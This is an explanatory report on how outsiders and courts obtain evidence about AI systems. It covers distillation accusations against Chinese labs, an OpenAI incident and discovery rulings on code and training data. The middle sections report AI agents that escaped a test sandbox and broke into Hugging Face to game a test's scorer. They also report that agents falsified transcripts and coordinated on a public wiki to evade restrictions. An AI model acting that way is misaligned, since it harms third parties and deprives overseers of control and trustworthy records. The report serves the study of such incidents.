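Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model in violation of its terms of use.

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of doing this. In a joint cybersecurity advisory (2026), they allege that the companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, partly through resellers that concealed the customer's identity. They add that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

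For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies list the models and skills that each company supposedly targeted, without account records or dates for each model. The DeepSeek list can't be right as written. The agencies say DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But they date R1 to early 2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't come out until August and September of that year. The mistake may be only in the dates, but it is a reason to want the underlying records.

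Anthropic had given more detail in February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It attributed about 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax, through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts in all. It said it identified the companies from IP addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, reports from industry partners. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. Details of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

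If this is accurate, it is strong evidence about who was using Claude. Anthropic said it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but the post contains only Anthropic's description of the records and an approximation of one prompt. According to Lawfare, OpenAI and Google also reported distillation that month, and Google cited 100,000 queries to Gemini.

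In September, Anthropic made a larger accusation, this time against Alibaba. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports Anthropic's figures as more than 151 million exchanges from over 3,500 accounts between May and July 2026. That is an average of about 43,000 exchanges per account, or 470 a day. No person types that much, but a legitimate business running Claude inside its own software could easily reach that volume.

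The Chinese government rejected the US agencies' accusations. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, attributed China's progress to "technological self-reliance and strength" (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). The commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and said that American companies distill models too (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). Neither reply addresses whether particular accounts belonged to the accused companies.

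A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, had given a more specific answer in July, when a White House adviser accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. Xian pointed out that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). Two weeks is far too short to train such a model from scratch, so Fable can't account for most of K3. But it is long enough to add some examples in the last stage of training, and the agencies later named several older Claude models as sources too. Anthropic says in its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) that, with one exception, none of the misuse cases involved Fable or Mythos-class models.

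Outputs could add to this evidence by showing that two models resemble each other, for instance in their phrasing, unusual mistakes or the name they give for themselves. But resemblance doesn't show which model came first or how the similarity arose. The web contains a lot of text that Claude and ChatGPT wrote, and a company that collects web pages will train on some of it even without opening an account with Anthropic or OpenAI. Only account records can show who sent requests to a model, how many they sent and when.

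Account records show that a company received a model's outputs, but not that it trained on them. Staff at an AI company may use a rival's model for ordinary work or to compare it with their own. The US agencies themselves say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for internal software development. The accused company's training data would show whether it trained on the outputs.

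Without that data, a developer could alter its replies to suspected accounts in a distinctive way, then check whether the rival's model reproduces the alterations, much as a publisher plants a marker in its web pages. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend altering replies to suspected accounts, but only to make them less useful for training. Anthropic's February post doesn't describe any test that traced Claude's replies into a competitor's model.

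## What can journalists and outside researchers find out without legal powers?

Anthropic could accuse its rivals of distillation because it held the account records. Journalists and independent researchers have no such records, but they can find copies of some training datasets online.

In August 2023, Alex Reisner of The Atlantic searched a copy of Books3 for ISBNs and used them to identify more than 170,000 titles. His search showed which books were in the collection, but not who had trained models on it. Meta had already named Books3 as a source in its paper on the first Llama model, and a Bloomberg spokesperson confirmed that the company had used it for BloombergGPT. That October, authors including Mike Huckabee, the former governor of Arkansas, sued Meta, Bloomberg and others over the use of the books.

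Two press investigations of Meta's chatbots relied on test accounts, insiders and a leaked document. The Wall Street Journal held hundreds of test conversations, some from accounts registered to children, and reported in April 2025 that the chatbots would take part in sexual role-play. Meta called the tests "manufactured", much as OpenAI had said of The New York Times's prompts. But sources inside Meta also described staff concerns to the Journal, and Meta restricted the chatbots after hearing the findings. In August, Reuters obtained more than 200 pages of Meta's internal rules, which permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and deleted the passage. New Mexico's attorney general was already suing Meta over child safety, and a January 2026 filing in that case quoted staff messages about the chatbots that the state had obtained in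 discovery.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Readers could check some of this themselves because Books3 was in circulation and the chatbots were open to the public. They couldn't check a July 2026 incident in the same way, because it began in OpenAI's private tests and the main model was an internal prototype that no customer could use. OpenAI was testing AI agents (models that use computers to carry out tasks) on hacking problems when the agents broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in an attempt to cheat on the test.

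The first public account of the attack was Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July. The company had used a log of more than 17,000 events to work out that an AI system carried out the attack and to identify the datasets and credentials it had reached. The company did not know which model was responsible.

OpenAI says it detected suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its part in the attack when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

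The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August has 37 pages, according to Fortune (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, has 91. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study risks from AI, produced it at OpenAI's invitation. On 4 September, Reuters described another episode in a story that ran in The Jerusalem Post as *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked German website, company reveals*. Independent researchers had found thousands of posts on a German wiki, beginning in May, by what appeared to be OpenAI's agents.

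| Source | Evidence | What it added | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own server logs, and later some of the agents' logs | What the agents did and took at Hugging Face | Could not at first identify the model, and had to infer the motive |
| OpenAI | Its internal records and staff | Missed warnings, and when OpenAI detected the attack | OpenAI chose what to include |
| Insiders quoted in The Jerusalem Post's Reuters story | Accounts from unnamed people | What OpenAI knew about the wiki, and disputes over widening its inquiry | Readers cannot question the sources, and OpenAI denies part of the story |
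| Wijk and colleagues | About 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files | How many agents took part, how they cooperated and why | Restricted questions and dates, and no use of the main model |
| Wiki researchers | Public posts and server logs | Earlier activity on the open internet | Indirect evidence of who ran the agents |

Hugging Face later expanded its account with logs it recovered from an outside server the agents had used as a base. In a timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), it reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. According to Hugging Face, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed connected to the test. Such logs are good evidence of what an intruder did and when, but weaker evidence of motive. Hugging Face could only infer that the agents had come to steal the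 test's solutions.

In its report, OpenAI admits facts that no outsider could have reported. Agents had been leaving each other notes on an internal server since May, and an internal team saw some of this activity around 26 May. On 27 June an alert led staff to the hacking test, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity made the server unavailable, and staff then found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, made changes and resumed the tests on 7 July, the day before the events that led to the break-in.

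A company has little reason to invent facts like these about itself. OpenAI also says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate its key findings. But readers can't see the underlying records, so they can't tell what else those records contain.

### The invited investigation

OpenAI and the outside researchers agreed terms on 29 July. Wijk and colleagues set them out as follows.

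- Three researchers took part: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was working for METR on contract. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits.
- They would answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the nature of the test contributed. OpenAI asked for the question about the test.
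- OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and virtually all the records that the researchers analyzed date from 7 to 13 July.
- OpenAI supplied the transcripts and a copy of the agents' main message board. The researchers could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.
- They could not query the main model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted this model, and that its own researchers could not use it either.
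- OpenAI could redact any non-public information, except a general description of the scope and terms.
- The researchers took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The redactions were fairly limited. OpenAI let the researchers quote no more than thirty passages of the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased others. It also removed some context about the main model's training and use. The researchers say that, except where they note it, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions.

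They established that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had already been active on the message board for some hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal prototype, and the other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

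The transcripts also included the reasoning that the agents wrote out as they worked. Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Hugging Face had supposed that they wanted to steal the solutions. A model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why it acts, but it is more direct evidence than anything in Hugging Face's logs.

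OpenAI had added the question of whether the test contributed, and the researchers found that it probably did. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way, and an agent with an impossible task tends to look for ways to cheat. The finding is useful, but it also suits OpenAI, which didn't design the test. However, OpenAI decided to run it, and did so with some safeguards off.

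The researchers also had to check that they had the right records. For their first two visits, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search can easily miss agents that used the message board but left few traces of the attack. After the researchers pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI gave them a larger, overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, which it found with a simple search for agents that had used the board.

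The researchers tested their coverage by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data had written well over 95% of the relevant messages, but gaps within the transcripts reduced their coverage of the agents' activity on the board to a bit over 90%. They revised their findings substantially as the data improved, so stopping after the planned two days would have produced a much worse report.

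Even a complete set of transcripts would not have been fully reliable, because some agents had learned to falsify them. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries. The researchers found only small, obvious experiments in falsification, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

The three researchers could not read more than a thousand transcripts in six days, when many ran to millions of tokens, so they gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. It missed a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts it was reading. The researchers say they cannot rule out that it lied. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reports that they warned this dependence could weaken the investigation.

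The commercial models that Hugging Face tried first had refused to process the attack data, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to an open model, GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines. OpenAI solved the same problem for METR by turning off the relevant safeguards in GPT-5.6 Sol, so the researchers needed the company's help both to get the evidence and to read it.

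The agreement excluded the messages that agents exchanged during training since May, the agents' compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July, and any attacks on targets other than Hugging Face. The researchers did not assess the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, or the company's investigation and plans to prevent a repeat. They also did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

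### An excellent precedent?

Wijk and colleagues call their work "an excellent precedent" for independent investigation. OpenAI brought them in while its own inquiry was still under way, invited them back twice, and gave them a thousand more transcripts when they said their data was incomplete. Nine OpenAI researchers answered their questions in some depth.

They also disclose a conflict that any invited investigator faces. They knew their report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. But they say they stand by their conclusions.

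Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes about AI policy, argued that the terms prevented an independent inquiry. Other critics want AI companies to give outsiders the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates an air crash, and want the law to require this after serious incidents. METR had also asked for more access. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation needs complete transcripts, staff interviews, the ability to run every model involved and a way to search the training data. Its researchers got most of the transcripts and some interviews, but could not run the main model or search its training data.

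This mattered because transcripts show only what the agents did on one occasion. By running the prototype again under different conditions, the researchers could have tested whether it would attack another company, or stop if a human told it to. Searching its training data could have shown how often it had done similar things before.

The critics' objection is weak against the findings about 7 to 13 July, because the researchers read raw records, tested them for gaps and were frank about errors. The objection is much stronger on whether OpenAI responded properly and whether the incident was part of a pattern. The report has no findings on either question, so OpenAI cannot cite the report as evidence in its favor. Within ten days, outsiders had found evidence of a pattern without the company's help.

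### What the agents left on other people's computers

In late August, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd were searching the internet with colleagues for signs of unauthorized agents. They asked Moonshot's model Kimi K3 to suggest kinds of website where agents might be able to post (Willison 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*). One suggestion was early wikis, and the researchers then found DseWiki, a largely abandoned site for German programmers.

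Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits by agents, while Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) gives 18,000 messages under 3,700 names. The agents used the wiki to share test answers and advice on getting around OpenAI's restrictions. They started posting on 24 May and made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. They stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July.

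At first, several clues of unequal value suggested that these were OpenAI's agents. About half the names, such as "OpenAIResearcher", suggested a link with the company. Public server logs showed that much of the activity came from Microsoft's cloud service Azure, which OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many other companies. OpenAI employees also visited the site repeatedly after the posts had stopped and before the story came out. These visits were stronger evidence, because a hoaxer could have imitated the names and rented the servers but would have had trouble arranging the visits.

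Insiders then provided information missing from the public traces. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the wiki weeks earlier and kept quiet about it while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the German activity was unrelated to the breach and would not have belonged in a report on it. ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* says the researchers agree that the two groups of agents were distinct. This explains why the August report did not mention the wiki, but not why OpenAI had not disclosed it elsewhere.

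Four people also said that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look at the broader pattern, but that others in the company, including legal advisers, had resisted. The spokesperson denied that the legal team had "discouraged investigation of the incident". Willison describes this denial as specific and quite narrow. It doesn't cover resistance from anyone outside the legal team, and "the incident" might mean only one of the episodes. Outsiders can't settle who is right without documents or named witnesses. Willison also doubts that a cover-up would have made sense, because the evidence was already on public websites.

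METR's researchers could hardly have found the wiki posts in the transcripts they received, which came from one hacking test that began on 7 July, five days after the last burst of posts. Other agents doing other work had written the posts. The researchers knew in general terms that OpenAI's models had been improvising message boards since May, because OpenAI had said so publicly and several of its staff had told them, but they had agreed not to investigate this. Von Arx and Byrd had no agreement with OpenAI, so they could follow the evidence to any site.

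Hugging Face's logs were also independent of OpenAI. They recorded what the agents took, whereas METR's remit did not cover the extent of the damage. Hugging Face used them to disclose the attack five days before OpenAI acknowledged responsibility. Outsiders can now check the two companies' accounts against each other. Both date the main intrusion to the days before 13 July, and METR's transcripts support Hugging Face's statement that it cut the agents off that day.

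Other people can also recheck the wiki findings, which they can't do with METR's transcripts. The researchers published their data, and Willison turned it into a searchable database within hours. Another group has used the logs to test how well AI models can reproduce the investigation. But the data is incomplete, because the researchers withheld some server logs to protect IP addresses, and the wiki's moderator had deleted many posts as spam before anyone knew what they were.

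Outsiders also need luck to find public traces. These agents happened to write on a site that kept its edit history. Agents that exchange messages only on a company's internal server, as those in the Hugging Face attack mostly did, leave nothing for a volunteer to find.

Volunteers had linked at least 14 sites to the agents by 10 September, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), but much of this was unconfirmed, and OpenAI had acknowledged only the wiki. Copycats are unlikely to have written the posts made before the story broke on 4 September. It is harder to rule out another developer's agents, because other companies' models have also improvised message boards.

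## When will a court order a developer to give access?

Volunteers who suspect that a rogue agent belongs to OpenAI can't make the company open its records. A litigant can ask a judge to order access, but the judge will want some reason to think the records matter, and the best evidence of that is often in the records themselves. Cen and colleagues call this a Catch-22, and they call the result the "privatization of proof" because a company can demand a justification that only its own files could supply.

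In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software screens job applications, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability in more than a hundred rejections. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. The judge found the speed and pattern of the rejections suspicious enough to let the case proceed. Mobley's lawyers then asked for the data Workday had used to check its tool for bias. Workday replied that no such data existed because the tool was "an algorithm, not a model". The lawyers produced a Workday fact sheet that described statistical tests for bias, but the court accepted the company's answer, which the lawyers could not have disproved without Workday's files.

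### The TrueAllele cases

Courts have been ruling for more than fifteen years on access to TrueAllele, a program that analyzes DNA samples too small or too mixed for traditional methods. The program, made by the private company Cybergenetics, calculates how much more probable the DNA data are if the suspect contributed to the sample than if an unrelated person did. When prosecutors present this figure, defendants often ask for the program's source code, its human-readable instructions, to check the calculation.

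In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeals court canceled a trial judge's order to disclose TrueAllele's code. The defense's expert had shown that she understood the program's method, and the appeals judges inferred from this that she didn't need the code. They pointed to patents, articles and validation studies (tests of whether a program gives correct answers). Mark Perlin, the program's developer and a prosecution witness, had produced most of this evidence. The judges' reasoning put the defense at a disadvantage either way, because an expert who understood less would have struggled to explain why she needed the code.

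In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey reached the opposite result. Police had arrested Pickett after a fatal shooting in Jersey City, and TrueAllele linked him to a revolver and a ski mask. Perlin declared that the code ran to about 170,000 lines and that reading it at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. He also said the company had already supplied more than thirty validation studies.

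The judges found that none of the studies examined whether the code correctly carried out the published method. Perlin was an author of six of the seven peer-reviewed studies and had advised on the seventh. Upturn, an advocacy group, said the version used in Pickett's case was newer than any version in the studies. The judges wrote that "hiding the source code is not the answer" and held that Pickett's expert could examine it under a protective order.

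They did not give every defendant the same right. A defendant must first show a "particularized need", which a trial judge assesses by considering

- whether there is a rational basis for the request, including support from an expert,
- how specific the request is,
- how the court could protect the company's intellectual property, and
- anything else particular to the case.

Pickett's expert, Nathaniel Adams, met this standard with a 24-page declaration. He had already reviewed the code of two similar programs, FST and STRmix.

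The audit of FST gave the judges their best reason to doubt published descriptions. It found that the program had been leaving out locations in the genome, without telling users, whenever certain frequencies added up to more than 0.97. The New York City medical examiner's office, which had developed the program and used it in thousands of prosecutions, phased it out.

STRmix is a weaker example. The judges said a review of its code had uncovered false results in sixty cases, but they acknowledged that testing had detected the errors first. Two weeks after the ruling, STRmix (2021) responded that some of the briefs' information about its program was incorrect.

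Courts have usually refused to order Cybergenetics to disclose the code for TrueAllele. Cen and colleagues found 24 cases with an active dispute over the code, and courts denied disclosure in 21 of them. The exceptions were *Pickett*, the federal case *Ellis* and the Virginia case *Watson*. In all three, the defense could point to errors that outsiders had found in comparable software. An order against one developer can therefore give a litigant the justification needed for an order against another.

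Courts did not assess TrueAllele independently in each of the 21 refusals. The Pennsylvania court that accepted the program in 2012 relied on two studies, and Perlin was an author of both. Later courts, including the one in *Chubbs*, relied on that decision without looking much further. The Appellate Division described the resulting body of law as a "house of cards".

*Pickett* is still an imperfect precedent for lawsuits against AI developers. Pickett faced a murder charge and had a constitutional right to present a complete defense, but a newspaper suing OpenAI has no equivalent right. The prosecution had also chosen to use TrueAllele's output as evidence. A developer that doesn't rely on its model's output in court can more easily argue that nobody needs to inspect the code.

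### How judges have answered other objections

A court may reject the common developer argument that a general description of a system is enough, and still not order the developer to disclose more. In Houston, the school district used scores from a program called EVAAS to dismiss teachers. A federal judge held that a description of the method didn't let teachers verify their own scores. But he declined to make the program's owner, SAS, disclose its trade secrets, reasoning that the remedy for an unfair secret formula was to stop the district from using it. The district later agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they couldn't verify.

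The Houston case also shows that code may not be enough without data. The teachers' expert saw part of the code under a protective order but couldn't reproduce a single score, because each score depended on every other teacher's results.

The argument that existing studies suffice was more successful in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis challenged a sentence for which the judge had considered COMPAS, a secret formula that predicts reoffending. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted a New York study as evidence that COMPAS was reliable, though it noted that nobody had completed a study of Wisconsin's population. The court did not order disclosure of the formula, but it required future sentencing reports to include a written warning about the formula's limits. Such a warning doesn't help a defendant find an error in his own score.

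Companies also say that people made the decision and the software only assisted. In *Huskey v. State Farm*, two Black homeowners alleged that the insurer's automated tools subjected their claims to extra scrutiny. The first phase of discovery only allowed the plaintiffs to identify the tools, which numbered nearly two dozen. State Farm then asked to go straight to the question of whether the case could proceed as a class action, arguing that its employees decided each claim individually. The plaintiffs could hardly have answered that argument without evidence of how the tools worked. In June 2025 the court rejected the proposal and let discovery continue. UnitedHealth similarly tried and failed to limit discovery about nH Predict, although the court refused to give the plaintiffs the source code and underlying data.

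When a developer claims trade secrecy, judges usually restrict access rather than deny it. Privacy objections have had mixed success. In litigation over MiDAS, a Michigan system that wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud, the court ordered a state agency to produce a list of about 44,000 affected claimants that it had withheld under confidentiality laws. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds to producing ChatGPT conversations, but a court eventually ordered it to produce a large anonymized sample.

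The burden of producing data is a more serious objection for language models, because their training data is enormous. But a company may overstate the work involved. The Michigan agency proposed opening claimants' records screen by screen, printing each page and scanning it. Opposing lawyers answered that a single database query could export the same records. The judge couldn't settle the technical question without computer specialists, but warned that the agency could not use its control of the system to make the most burdensome method the starting point.

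### Weighing benefit against risk

Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test for these disputes. A judge first compares what each side has, including data, computing power and expertise. The request fails at once if the requesting party could prove its claim without more access, or couldn't prove it even with everything the developer has.

The judge next identifies the baseline, the least access that would let the requesting party reproduce the basis of its claim. In a hiring case, this might mean running a set of applications through the screening tool to see whether the alleged disparity appears. The request passes if

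(benefit of requested access ÷ risk of requested access) ≥ (benefit of baseline access ÷ risk of baseline access).

Finally, the developer may offer an alternative, such as a supervised search instead of a copy of the data. The alternative must be just as useful for proving the disputed point, and its benefits must be at least as great relative to its risks. A developer that values secrecy above everything else could instead accept an adverse inference, which lets the judge or jury assume that the missing evidence would have hurt the developer's case.

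The paper works through a case in which a publisher has several outputs that reproduce its paywalled articles. The developer replies that the model was only predicting ordinary journalistic language. The publisher passes the first step because the developer has the models, training data and logs that could settle the matter. The baseline level of access is permission to query all the relevant models, so that the publisher can systematically try to reproduce its articles.

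The publisher might prefer to search the training data. Cen and colleagues think a court could allow this, since a search would reveal little of such a huge collection, but would probably refuse a request for the full data or the weights. A court might also grant a request for anonymized user logs, though these would show how widely the copied text had spread and whether it replaced the publisher's product.

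Suppose that baseline access is worth $2 million to the publisher and creates a risk of $100,000, a ratio of 20. A search of the training data is worth $10 million and creates a risk of $250,000, a ratio of 40, so the request for a search passes. Access to the weights is worth $200 million, but there is a 2% chance of a leak that would cost the developer $10 billion. That makes the risk $200 million and the ratio 1, so the request for the weights fails.

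At the last step, the developer may object to providing old models. The publisher wants them as a control, to show that models released before an article appeared can't reproduce it. If running them is too expensive, the developer could offer to search its training data for the publisher's web addresses or for short sequences of words. The judge would have to decide whether that search is an adequate substitute for testing the old models.

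Cen and colleagues argue that a judge can compare benefit and risk by measuring both in money, or in any other unit used consistently. This is their answer to the objection that the two are different things and hard to put in common units. They measure benefit by what the requesting party would have to spend to get equivalent access on its own, and risk by the developer's possible loss, adjusted for how likely it is.

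The inequality requires less than this. Rearranged, it holds when the request multiplies the benefit by at least as much as it multiplies the risk. In the example, searching the training data gives five times the baseline benefit for two and a half times the risk, while access to the weights gives 100 times the benefit for 2,000 times the risk. A judge could compare these multiples without deciding how many dollars of lost secrecy a piece of evidence justifies.

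The definition of benefit is harder to defend. It counts a model's weights as a large benefit because they are extremely expensive to reproduce, even if they would prove little. The paper acknowledges that its measure leaves out the chance of proving the claim, because nobody can know that chance in advance, and relies on the final step to trim excessive requests. Outsiders would also find it difficult to challenge the estimate of risk, since the developer knows most about its own secrets and security.

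Judges already have a more modest way around the Catch-22. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a 2003 employment case, a worker wanted emails stored on backup tapes that were expensive to restore. The court used a sample to estimate whether restoring the rest was worth the cost, then ordered the restoration and made the worker pay part of it. A sample of training data or logs could justify a larger request in the same way.

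### Rulings on generative models

Copyright plaintiffs have had some success in getting access to training data. *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025), a note by the law firm Debevoise, describes an order of 27 January 2025 in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*. The writers suing OpenAI wanted the complete English Colang dataset, which the company had used to train GPT-4. OpenAI offered only documents of at least 20,000 words. The plaintiffs argued that this would miss some copies of their work, and the judge ordered OpenAI to provide the whole dataset under security measures.

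Earlier that month, in *Richard Kadrey, et al. v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California had made a finer distinction. Meta had already produced the data from the main stage of training. The authors suing Meta also wanted data from post-training, the later stage in which a developer shapes a model's answers, because they suspected that some of it contained their books. A Meta employee had testified that post-training data was "based on" a collection that presumably included copyrighted works, but he did not clearly say that the post-training data contained the works themselves.

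Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson decided that this was enough. He reasoned that the authors couldn't prove what was in data they had never seen, and didn't have to prove their case before getting discovery. He ordered Meta to produce the post-training data for its "Intellectual Property" safety category. Meta objected that any books in it would duplicate material it had already handed over, but Hixson replied that each additional copy could be another infringement.

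He refused data for other safety categories, such as hate and elections, because the original request concerned only efforts to stop the models from reproducing copyrighted text. He also refused the raw material from which Meta had prepared its post-training data, which he considered too large and of doubtful value. He based this second refusal on Meta's paper about Llama 2, in which the company said it had set aside millions of low-quality examples. Cen and colleagues object that the passage was written to explain how Meta selected its data, not to measure the burden of producing it. The criticism is fair, although the plaintiffs still received the data closest to their claim.

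Courts have reached different decisions about access to source code in different kinds of case. Debevoise reports that the court in The New York Times's suit allowed inspection of ChatGPT's code in a secure room without an internet connection. In *X Corp. and X.AI LLC v. Apple Inc., et al* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas refused to give Elon Musk's companies X and xAI access to OpenAI's code. The companies had sued Apple and OpenAI over ChatGPT's exclusive place in the iPhone's operating system, and said they needed the code to show that Apple could also have included xAI's chatbot, Grok.

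OpenAI had already provided technical information about the relevant interfaces and offered not to argue in its defense that its source code made the integration infeasible. Magistrate Judge Hal Ray held on 22 January 2026 that the code was irrelevant to whether Apple had unlawfully excluded Grok. Even if it were relevant, he wrote, the plaintiffs would first have to seek the information from less sensitive sources. That requirement is reasonable where such sources exist, particularly when the party asking is a direct competitor. It would be much harsher on a plaintiff whose claim concerned an undocumented feature of the code. In September, Katz (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims* that the case against OpenAI was continuing.

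None of these rulings, and none in the cases that Cen and colleagues surveyed, required a developer to hand over the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). Their survey could have missed one, because many discovery orders are hard to find in court files. The nearest equivalent they describe is *K.W. v. Armstrong*, in which the State of Idaho had to disclose the weight of each variable in a formula that set disabled people's care budgets. People can read such a formula, but not a language model's weights.

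Copyright plaintiffs have little reason to seek a model's weights when training data gives more direct proof of copying. Weights could matter more in a case about harmful behavior, especially if the developer had withdrawn the model. Even then, a judge might instead order the developer to run the old version and let the plaintiff's expert query it.

### Evidence held by companies outside the lawsuit

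When a plaintiff sues an employer or a school, a software supplier may have the evidence. The Houston school district, for example, said it couldn't produce the EVAAS code because SAS had it. The plaintiff can subpoena the supplier, but Rule 45 gives a company outside the lawsuit extra protection against undue burden and the disclosure of trade secrets.

This protection has limits. New York City's medical examiner was not a party to the federal prosecution that led to the FST audit, but a judge still refused to cancel the subpoena for the code. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, one of the MiDAS cases, the state agency estimated that checking contractors' emails for legally privileged material would cost $1.5 million. The court refused to excuse the agency or make the other side reimburse it, because the agency controlled how much it spent on the review.

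Even a valid subpoena may not secure the evidence. For eight months, the Michigan agency failed to comply with demands for database files, design documents and emails. It had voluntarily handed over only eleven emails when the court ordered it to produce the material. It later disclosed that several contractors' mailboxes no longer existed. Some had been deleted after the agency had been told to preserve evidence.

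A cloud software company may also object that its customers own the data it stores. In the Workday case, Mobley's lawyers wanted records of who had applied for jobs, what scores they received and who advanced. Workday said the records belonged to the employers, although Workday stored them on its servers. The lawyers subpoenaed the employers, who referred them back to Workday. Workday instead offered data used to train part of its software, but that data would not show how the software had treated actual applicants.

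## How are weights, source code and training data inspected?

After a court orders access or a developer agrees to it, the two sides must still settle who may inspect the material, where, and what they may take away. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, OpenAI introduced one of the first protocols written specifically for training data, dated September 2024. Sterne Kessler, a law firm, notes that litigants in other cases have since borrowed it. According to Futurism, this was the first time OpenAI had let outsiders view its training data, and they could do so only in a secure room at its San Francisco headquarters.

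### Inside the inspection room

The computer in the room was not connected to the internet or any other network, Law360 reported in *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024). A news report quoted in the forum thread *Open AI to show its work* adds that visitors had to sign a nondisclosure agreement and a log, show identification, and leave their phones, cameras and computers outside. They could not copy the data, but they could take notes on a computer that OpenAI provided and copy the notes to another device at the end of the day while the company's representatives watched.

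OpenAI agreed to similar terms with The New York Times and the Daily News in October 2024. Under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2024), the newspapers had to give five days' notice of an inspection and name each new visitor five business days ahead. OpenAI supplied a file listing the datasets and explaining how to search them. Its staff could watch the visitors only from outside the room and only to prevent unauthorized copying.

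The newspapers' experts could write down how many matches a search had found, but not the matching text. To take a passage out, they had to save it in a folder called "Print Request". OpenAI then had seven business days to hand it over or to object that the request was excessive or unjustified. As a side effect, the developer learns which passages its opponents consider important.

A protective order also sorts evidence into tiers by who may see it. A magistrate judge signed the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025) for the suits authors had brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York. The order effectively has four tiers.

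| Tier | Main people who may see the material, besides the court |
|---|---|
| Confidential | Outside lawyers, experts, and the opposing side's own staff where the case requires it |
| Attorneys' eyes only | Outside lawyers, vetted experts and designated in-house lawyers |
| Outside counsel's eyes only (for agreements with other companies) | Outside lawyers and vetted experts |
| Source code | Outside lawyers and up to three vetted outside experts |

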